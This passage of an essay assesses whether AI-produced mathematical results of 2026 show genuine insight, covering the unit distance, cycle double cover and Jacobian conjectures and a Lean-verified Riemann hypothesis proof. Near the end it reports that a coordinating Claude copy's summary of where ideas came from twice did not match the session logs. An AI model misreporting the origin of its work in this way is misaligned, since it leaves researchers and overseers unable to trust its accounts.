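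Searching earlier literature can show that an idea is old but can't prove that it is new. Language models have made these searches much better, as GPT-5's finds in October 2025 showed. A sceptic could give a finished proof to a model from a different company and ask it for the closest earlier result. An expert would still have to judge how close the match is, for the same reasons Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed.

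Asking the system for its sources helps only a little. When Jenne and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to cite any outside results it used, its answers cited an average of 3.3 works besides the paper containing the conjecture. But the model made a median of 18 web search calls per conjecture, and the researchers thought it was reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem. They turned off web search for the later rounds, in which about 60 per cent of the references were to named theorems or results. Citations also show only the sources a model lists, so they can't reveal which of the millions of documents in its training text suggested the idea.

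Full logs of prompts and messages can show whether a person supplied the key step, and OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all its prompts. But the agents' own messages while working on Navier–Stokes ran to about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,250 years to read them. A program could search the logs for the first appearance of the key idea if someone already knew what the idea was and how the agents phrased it. Even complete logs would begin after training had ended, so they could not settle Buckmaster's question about training data.

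### Models that stop at a chosen year

Training a model only on text from before a discovery would remove most of these doubts. Hassabis has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and it makes predictions that a judge could check. By 1911, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Isaac Newton's theory could explain. General relativity accounts for this shift. It also predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.7 arcseconds, roughly twice the value Einstein had calculated in 1911. A model that derived both numbers from one set of equations would have done more than produce suggestive phrases.

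But a 1911 cutoff would leave some of the most important ideas in the training text. Einstein had realised in 1907 that, in a small enough region, the effects of gravity are the same as those of acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. A model that succeeded would be completing Einstein's programme. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would not show that the model could have started such a programme. A cutoff before 1907 would also test whether the model could come up with the starting idea.

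The historical models built so far are small. In 2025, a group led from the University of Zurich introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, each trained on about 80 billion tokens. They are intended mainly for studying how people of the time wrote and thought. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on more than 50 times as much text as Talkie. There may not be enough surviving digitised text from before 1911 to train anything like a current system, so a historical model could fail Hassabis's test simply because it is too weak.

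Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on writing programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, after showing it a few examples. It did much worse than a similar model trained on modern text, and most of its correct programs were very short or made small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change is small, but the model almost certainly did not memorize it from Python text.

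Keeping later text out is difficult too. Digital libraries contain wrong dates, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Talkie's output included some facts about the Second World War and its aftermath despite its 1930 cutoff. In a test of whether a model can derive general relativity on its own, one misdated physics textbook could invalidate the result.

The programmer Michael Hla tried to answer Hassabis's question more directly by training a small model on text from before 1900 and giving it the results of later landmark experiments. By his account, the model sometimes wrote that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, though he thought it was too small to make real discoveries. Unlike physicists in 1900, Hla knew which experiments had mattered and which sentences to look for in the model's answers, so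 his prompts supplied part of what a discoverer would have had to work out.

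## Do the AI mathematical results of 2026 show insight?

In February 2025, the AI researcher Abram Demski asked readers of the forum LessWrong, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* He was responding to Cole Wyeth's claim that large language models (LLMs) had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Demski's best counterexample was a rumour that an LLM had rescued a chemist's failed synthesis by suggesting a change that the chemist could not find anywhere online.

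Readers' suggestions were not much stronger. One was FunSearch's record for a puzzle about placing points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, but only a few of the millions of programs the system generated reached it. Another was a paper for which LLMs proposed a conjecture, the human authors proved it, and LLMs then found a more elegant proof. Months later, Wyeth still thought the examples weak and was surprised that nobody had offered better ones.

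Wyeth had said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. Another participant argued that occasional successes could be luck, so LLMs should have to produce and recognise insights by themselves at least as often as human scientists do. By summer 2026, AI systems had clearly met Wyeth's standard. The stricter standard is much harder to assess, because it requires counting failures and identifying which successes contain an insight.

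### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős did better by changing the scale of the grid. If one unit equals five grid steps, a point can have 12 neighbours at unit distance instead of four, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. A squared distance of 65 (5 × 13) allows 16 neighbours, and 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) allows 32. Each new prime factor that is one more than a multiple of four doubles the number.

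The number of neighbours grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n<sup>4/3</sup>.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians explain and assess the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from larger number fields, which are systems that extend the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomial equations. The degree of a field is the number of dimensions in its grid, which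 is two for Erdős's grid. The new construction takes the points in a bounded region of a grid with 2f dimensions, where f is a whole number, and projects them onto the plane. Two projected points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, so the model needed fields with many numbers of absolute value 1.

It got them by raising the degree of the field instead of enlarging the region. As f grows, the set has at most A<sup>f</sup> points, and each point has on average at least about B<sup>f</sup> neighbours at unit distance, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. The number of neighbours is then at least a fixed power of the number of points, which contradicts the conjecture. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, for example, the number of pairs at unit distance would grow at least as fast as n<sup>1.1</sup>.

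The exponent in the mathematicians' version is only about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, so the extra factor reaches 2 only when the number of points has about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits. This gain is still enough to refute the conjecture, because the conjecture covers arbitrarily large sets.

Most parts of the proof already existed. Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the construction, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument in 2007. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of suitable fields, and others later used these towers to design error-correcting codes. According to the nine mathematicians, a novel ingredient was letting the fields' degree grow without limit.

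Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people would have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives Erdős's bound whichever field is chosen, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

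Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that if experts like them had set out a month earlier to find a counterexample, and had worked on it for as long as they spent on the AI's proof, they would have found one. If she is right, S(n, t) is already high when n is about nine and t is a few weeks. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. Tsimerman's failure is some evidence against her estimate, but he worked on the problem only briefly. The nine can't test the estimate themselves now because they all know the answer.

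Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it instead. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

He also suggests a way to measure the difficulty of a proof. If an expert needs k bits of hints and then time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>k</sup> + t, because without the hints the expert could try all 2<sup>k</sup> possibilities. For the unit distance problem, he offers three hints:

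1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Try fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes involved bounded.

The first is nominally one bit, but Gowers gives it more weight because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Sawin, who suggested the third, thought an expert would probably still have real work to do after it. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and that experts would have needed a much longer one to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on Erdős's related problem about distinct distances. He would still have recommended the AI's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation".

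Arul Shankar drew a stronger conclusion from the model's chain of thought, the working it wrote before its answer. He writes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Most of the chain of thought was about building a counterexample. The model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, and when it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. The process he describes involved a lot of search, but the model also had to recognise which idea was worth pursuing, and no outside checker could have identified that idea at the time.

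Within weeks, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) reused the idea in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures. He had conjectured that as a finite set of numbers gets larger, at least one of two counts always grows almost as fast as the square of the set's size: the number of different sums of two members, or the number of different products. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n have only 2n − 1 different sums, but the number of different products grows almost as fast as n². The first n powers of 2 have only 2n − 1 products but about n²/2 sums. Bloom and colleagues built sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than the square of the set's size by a fixed power. They multiplied a box of algebraic integers, which has few sums, by a collection of units, which has few products, in fields whose degree grows with the set.

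They say that the OpenAI result inspired them to revisit the problem with fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and it suggested one short lemma, but people had all the main ideas. Their construction needed much less number theory than the unit distance proof, so technical difficulty alone probably didn't stop anyone from finding it earlier. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the same construction can't give a counterexample to the conjecture in any fixed field, so it needs fields of growing degree.

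*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (Pohoata, 2026) also uses fields of high degree, to determine how far n points can stay from lines through the other points. Pohoata notes that the fields serve a different purpose in his proof, so his paper is weaker evidence that the AI's method itself has spread.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a collection of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph, so no closed loop can contain one. The cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s, is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops such that every edge lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, because each of the 12 edges borders two faces.

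OpenAI announced a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July 2026. It is short enough to follow in outline from Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, who rewrote it for advanced undergraduates:

1. By a well-known reduction, it is enough to prove the conjecture for well-connected graphs with exactly three edges at each vertex.
2. A theorem that François Jaeger proved in the 1970s gives each edge a label of three binary digits, not all zero, so that the three labels at every vertex add up to 000 when 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example, the labels might be 100, 010 and 110.
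3. The eight possible three-digit strings now serve as colours. The aim is to give each edge two colours so that every colour appears an even number of times at every vertex. The edges of any one colour then split into loops, and each edge lies on two loops because it has two colours.
4. This is easy at a single vertex. If the labels are a, b and c, choose any string t and give the first edge the colours t + b and t + c, the second t + a and t + c, and the third t + a and t + b. Each colour then appears twice.
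5. The difficulty is to choose t at every vertex so that the two ends of each edge agree on its colours. This is a system of linear equations, which has a solution unless some combination of the equations leads to a contradiction. The proof shows that any possible contradiction comes down to a sum that counts certain edges once at each end. Such a sum is always even, and so equals zero here.

Geelen's *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) also summarises the proof as using linear algebra to get from Jaeger's labels to a colouring. Both ingredients were decades old. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that Thomas Bloom traces the core ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper did not cite. Bloom calls OpenAI's proof "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s.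 He suspects that the obvious labelling of the edges fails and that people who tried it gave up, while the AI kept trying small variations.

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* shows how much of this persistence its staff had asked for. The prompt let the model run up to 64 agents at once and told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The model finished in just under an hour. The prompt also told it to keep most agents from knowing which approach looked best, so that they would not all follow the same one, and to have other agents look for flaws in every candidate proof.

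The model was also prompted to assume that a proof existed. This gave it what Gowers calls the first hint, although the hint helped less here than in the unit distance problem because the conjecture turned out to be true. The prompt listed about ten kinds of approach to explore, including "flow formulations", the family to which Jaeger's labels belong. Anyone who knew the subject would have listed flow formulations, so including them was not much of a clue.

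Sixty-four agents working for an hour is far less effort than graph theorists had put into the conjecture. But that figure covers one successful run, and Bloom notes that AI companies work on many open problems at once and report only the successes.

Oum points out that the proof gives a cover with at most eight parts, one for each colour, whereas graph theorists conjecture that five are enough. That conjecture is still open, as is the strong embedding conjecture, a stronger statement that helped motivate the original problem. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) cites OpenAI's proof, but a citation alone doesn't show that other mathematicians are using the idea.

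### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions uses three polynomial formulas to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, but it might still send two distant points to the same place. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant must have a polynomial inverse, which would mean that it never sends two points to the same place.

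On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a map that does. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives its three formulas:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student could check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof assistant by 20 July, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with raising the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

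How the model found the map is much less clear. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, forum user SonOfLilit noted that nobody had published the model's chain of thought, and tried to reconstruct a route to the map. One copy of Claude Fable received the answer and wrote a guide that didn't give it away. A second copy followed the guide, and the user added or removed hints depending on how hard that copy found the task. This is an easy way to estimate how many hints a solver needs, but it shows only that such a route exists. The model may have found the map in another way. Anthropic has disclosed that the original prompt included some encouragement, but that is little evidence of where the idea came from.

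Blind search can't have found the polynomials in the map. Polynomials of degrees 7, 6 and 4 in three variables have 239 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>114</sup> combinations. By comparison, the counterexample that disproved a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's in 1966, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, was within reach of a direct computer search. Something must have narrowed the choice of polynomials enormously, whether the model's own idea, a pattern from the literature or a suggestion from a person, and the published record doesn't show which.

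People found good explanations within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates an infinite family of similar maps to 20 July and David Speyer's geometric explanation to 23 July. Speyer showed that the map comes from sweeping out the tangent lines of a curve, and Gao used this to build counterexamples in every dimension above two. AI helped with the explanations too. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (2026) reports that Andy Jiang used it to find a geometric account the day after Alpöge's post.

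*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) describes a simpler route. It starts from the polynomial x + x²y, takes x + x²y + x³z as the simplest natural extension, and looks for two other polynomials to go with it. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled. This suggests a person could have found the map with one good guess and some algebra. But the author already knew that a counterexample existed in three dimensions, and roughly what it looked like.

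### How the three results meet the criteria

Applying the seven criteria for insight to the three results gives this comparison:

| Criterion | Unit distance | Cycle double cover | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able people had failed with the tools available | Yes, though few had tried to disprove it | Yes | Yes |
| The key idea is brief and works as a hint | Brief; nobody has properly tested it as a hint | Brief; untested as a hint | Not known for the model's own route |
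| The idea is new to the problem and came from the system | Largely | Partly; the core ideas go back to 1983 | Unknown |
| It connects fields that earlier work had not | Partly; Erdős had already used simpler number theory | No | Unknown |
| The system needed few attempts | The published proof came from one run | One run of up to 64 agents, in under an hour | Unknown |
| It depends on a concept the problem doesn't mention | Yes, but an existing one | Yes, but an existing one | No |
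| Others have used the idea elsewhere | Yes, within weeks | Not clearly | Mainly to build more counterexamples |

The unit distance result is the best candidate for an insight, although all the evidence on whether it meets the second criterion comes from people who had already seen the proof. The cycle double cover proof is an impressive recombination, and its final step may well have been new. The Jacobian result may contain the deepest idea of the three, or hardly any idea. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts and the chain of thought.

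### What larger numbers of results add

In August, OpenAI released proofs for ten more problems, produced by an internal version of its next model. It said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade, and that each proof had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI included Lean versions of the results and an account of how the model reached each proof, which the model wrote from its unpublished working. The account is better than none, but readers can't check it against that working.

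OpenAI's October release of 372 solutions at least included a rough number of attempts. About 156 of the solutions have complete Lean proofs, and people must check the other 216 or so by hand. At a week each, this would take one expert more than four years, and checking correctness would still not show which proofs contained a new idea. The release is therefore much better evidence of the model's success rate than of its originality.

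Mathematical discovery as a whole has sped up less than the famous cases might suggest. In its August note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR found that the discovery of mathematical results had "accelerated somewhat", while the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. METR warns that mathematical progress is harder to measure objectively and that companies may not publish everything they find. The note also came out two months before the October release.

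### Counterexamples and known techniques

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue that the AI results generally fall into two categories. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, as with the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques that experts on the problem did not know of or had not thought of using, as with the unit distance conjecture. Schneier and his co-author call these results "relatively low-hanging fruit for AI", because none required an extensive new theory.

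Schneier and his co-author's description fits the three cases well, but their two categories are so broad that almost any solution short of a new theory fits at least one of them. The unit distance result fits both. Putting a result in either category also doesn't show how hard the idea was to find. They partly accept this, since they count choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity.

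A lot of admired human work also fits the second category. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, compares the unit distance proof to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which are short, clever solutions to well-known problems. Dvir's 2008 proof used basic facts about polynomials that many undergraduates could follow. Mathematicians regard it as a breakthrough largely because others went on to develop the method, and Guth and Katz used polynomials in a related way to solve the distinct distances problem. So a proof that uses only familiar tools can still contain an important insight, and it may take years of other people's work to show it.

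Litt suggests that such solutions go unnoticed because experts become attached to the wrong approach or belief, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adds in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so it stays unsolved. He expects AI to find more "easy" solutions to supposedly hard problems.

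If these explanations are right, the successes of 2026 partly reflect how unevenly people had spread their attention across problems. Bloom thinks that only a small proportion of open problems will yield to existing theory and a lot of patience. If so, progress of this kind would slow once AI systems had solved those problems. Gowers, by contrast, predicts that AI will soon solve many problems that people will find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. A good test would be to have specialists record in advance which open problems they think need a new theory, and then see whether AI systems solve any of them.

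### New theories, definitions and questions

None of the three results introduced a theory, a definition or a question that other mathematicians have taken up. Bloom says the unit distance proof showed that number theory has more to offer discrete geometry than people suspected. But it didn't introduce the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. People also chose all three questions. Litt wrote in May that many mathematicians in his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long programmes instead of single problems, and that AI had had minimal impact there.

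Schneier and his co-author see the absence of new theories as a sign of a real limit in current systems, although they expect that limit to disappear "sooner rather than later". Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. There is little direct evidence for either prediction. It usually takes years to tell whether a new theory is valuable, and the unit distance proof was only about six months old in late November 2026.

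The absence may also reflect what companies ask for. A solved conjecture is easier to announce and check than a promising definition. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI told the model not to return partial results, isolated lemmas or reductions to other unproved conjectures. A model following those instructions would have had to keep working after finding a valuable new theory, unless the theory proved the conjecture.

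## What does the Riemann hypothesis proof show?

None of the three results from summer 2026 needed an extensive new theory, but many mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to need one. In March 2026, Terence Tao said a proof would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before, as Understanding AI reports. Eight months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. As far as anyone can tell, the proof is correct, but nobody can yet fully explain it.

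### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and formulas can estimate how many there are below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the percentage error shrinks towards zero as that number grows. The Riemann hypothesis would limit the error much more tightly.

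In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …, which he extended to values of s where the sum has no finite value. The variable s is a complex number a + bi, and a is its real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that these other zeros all have a real part of 1/2.

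A zero with real part a produces errors of roughly x<sup>a</sup> in the estimated number of primes below x. About 7 × 10<sup>57</sup> primes are smaller than 10<sup>60</sup>. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 10<sup>30</sup>, ignoring much smaller factors, so nearly half its digits are right. A zero with real part 0.9 would allow errors of about 10<sup>54</sup>.

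Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. But checking examples can mislead. Gauss's estimate of the number of primes is too high for every large number anyone has tested, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many larger ones.

### What the checkers confirmed

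On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no ordinary paper. The next day, people who develop and use Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

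They first had to confirm that the code proves the right statement. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Other people had written this version long before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to make their task easier. Two independent programs confirmed that their theorem matches Mathlib's version exactly.

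Dozens of people also compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all the files and kept the most detailed verification record. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a checker called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another called con-leche did so in about three. Five files exceeded a step limit in another checker but passed after Sutherland raised the limit. He found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis itself.

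A mistake could now survive only if several independently written programs all missed it. Formal proofs that rely on set theory show that two of those programs cannot accept a false proof.

The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The proof does not cover the many wider families of L-functions.

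The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute requires a proof to be published in a suitable outlet, at least two years to pass after publication, and mathematicians to generally accept the result, so it can't award the prize before late 2028.

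### How the argument works

Mathematicians proved close relatives of the Riemann hypothesis decades ago. These results concern function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. They limit how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. For instance, in arithmetic modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 matters, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 must have between 81 and 121 solutions. That range extends about twice the square root of 101 on either side of 101.

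In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found an unusually simple way to prove such limits. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at x = 3 because both the polynomial and its derivative, 2(x − 3), equal zero there. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated m times, there are at most D/m solutions. If the degree is 1,200 and each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 120 solutions.

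Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's. Stepanov's method depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so the new proof needed a substitute for repeated zeros.

The substitute is a long chain of theta lifts. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, and a theta lift converts an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. Alpöge writes that each lift mimics multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, which means about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million.

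Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict because a non-zero whole number divisible by 2<sup>20</sup>, for instance, cannot be smaller than 1,048,576.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide that links each step to the Lean code, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that use familiar methods. The estimate shows that a weighted sum over primes stays below x<sup>1/2 + 9ε</sup> for every x from Y to Y<sup>1.5</sup>. Here ε can be arbitrarily small, and suitable values of Y exist beyond any given size.

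The next step rules out zeros to the right of the line. If there were a zero with real part 0.6, the sum would have to exceed x<sup>0.55</sup> somewhere in each of these ranges once Y was large enough. But with ε = 0.005, the ceiling is x<sup>0.545</sup>, so there can be no such zero. The last step rules out zeros to the left. Riemann already knew that zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so one with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6, which the previous step excluded.

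### What nobody yet understands

Specialists understand the last two steps well, but as of early December 2026, nobody had published a complete, independently checked explanation of why the hard estimate holds.

In a footnote, Alpöge wrote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged he had not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Brian Conrad of Stanford University told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

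The length of the code is a poor measure of how complicated the idea is. Alpöge wrote in his note that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, but he later said this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also wrote that the code "is full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions they had produced with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than 0.5% of the original length.

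Volunteers had removed only about 8 per cent of the proof's code by deleting unused parts, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau's team expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it and then repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments, which suggests that the first proof was roundabout in places. The team said no mathematician had read even the short version in full.

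Rubinstein has also drafted an exposition with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. AI systems did much of the work on two other expositions, which are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. Root.cz reported on 1 December that neither had yet received a full independent human review.

Specialists can't say which parts of the argument are essential. The chain of √X lifts may be the main idea, or a complicated way of doing something simple. Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

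### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge says he steered the work toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting". One of the ideas was itself new and gave a very simple proof of a famous result related to the hypothesis. He then found the right setting for trying the combination on the real problem. After that, he says, Claude left him "in awe", with tens of contributions as surprising as the length of the chain.

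These were expert choices. Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might help. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compares the partnership to a skilled jockey on a fast horse. The comparison fits Alpöge's account of the early work better than his account of the end, when Claude seems to have chosen much of the approach itself.

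Alpöge describes only one of Claude's ideas in detail, the length of the chain, and it's hard to judge how original that idea was. In Stepanov's method, each zero repeats about as many times as the square root of the size of the number system, so √X is a natural guess for anyone who already has a chain and wants it to imitate repeated zeros. Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?" Chaining theta lifts at all may have been the larger idea. He writes that the toy setting "led us" to that, so it's unclear whether he or Claude thought of it first.

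Another AI system may have supplied part of the starting point. According to the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a Stepanov determinant and reaches the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. OpenAI's October release also included proofs that zeta has no zeros with real part above 11/12 or, more strongly, 7/8. Mathematicians had tried for more than a century to prove such a limit for any fixed number below 1. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several Lean proofs by other people that check or refine OpenAI's results. The public record doesn't show how much the November proof drew on OpenAI's work.

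Researchers could answer many of these questions from the logs of Alpöge's conversations with Claude, but Anthropic has not published them. It has published an account of an earlier attempt, in August 2026, when an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. The account is based on the complete logs of a 54-hour session in which one person talked to a coordinating copy of Claude, which gave written tasks to other copies. In two places, the coordinator's later summary of where an idea had come from did not match the logs. Alpöge's recollection of six weeks' work could easily contain similar mistakes. He has no obvious personal reason to give away credit, but he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and was about to list its shares on the stock market.

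Anthropic also hasn't disclosed which Claude version Alpöge used. If it was the August model, his expert guidance and the October results probably explain much of the improvement since August. If it was a much stronger model, we can learn little from the August failure about how much he contributed. Knowing the version would also help show whether OpenAI's results were in Claude's training text or Alpöge supplied them.

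The number of attempts Claude could make matters just as much. Trial and error works much better when each step can be checked separately, and Lean or Alpöge may have checked Claude's steps this way. A record of the failures would show how much trial and error there was. Without it, the proof is strong evidence that Alpöge and Claude could solve the problem together, but much weaker evidence of how good Claude's ideas were on any single attempt.

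### A new connection or a vast assembly?

Tony Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, favours the second description. He writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

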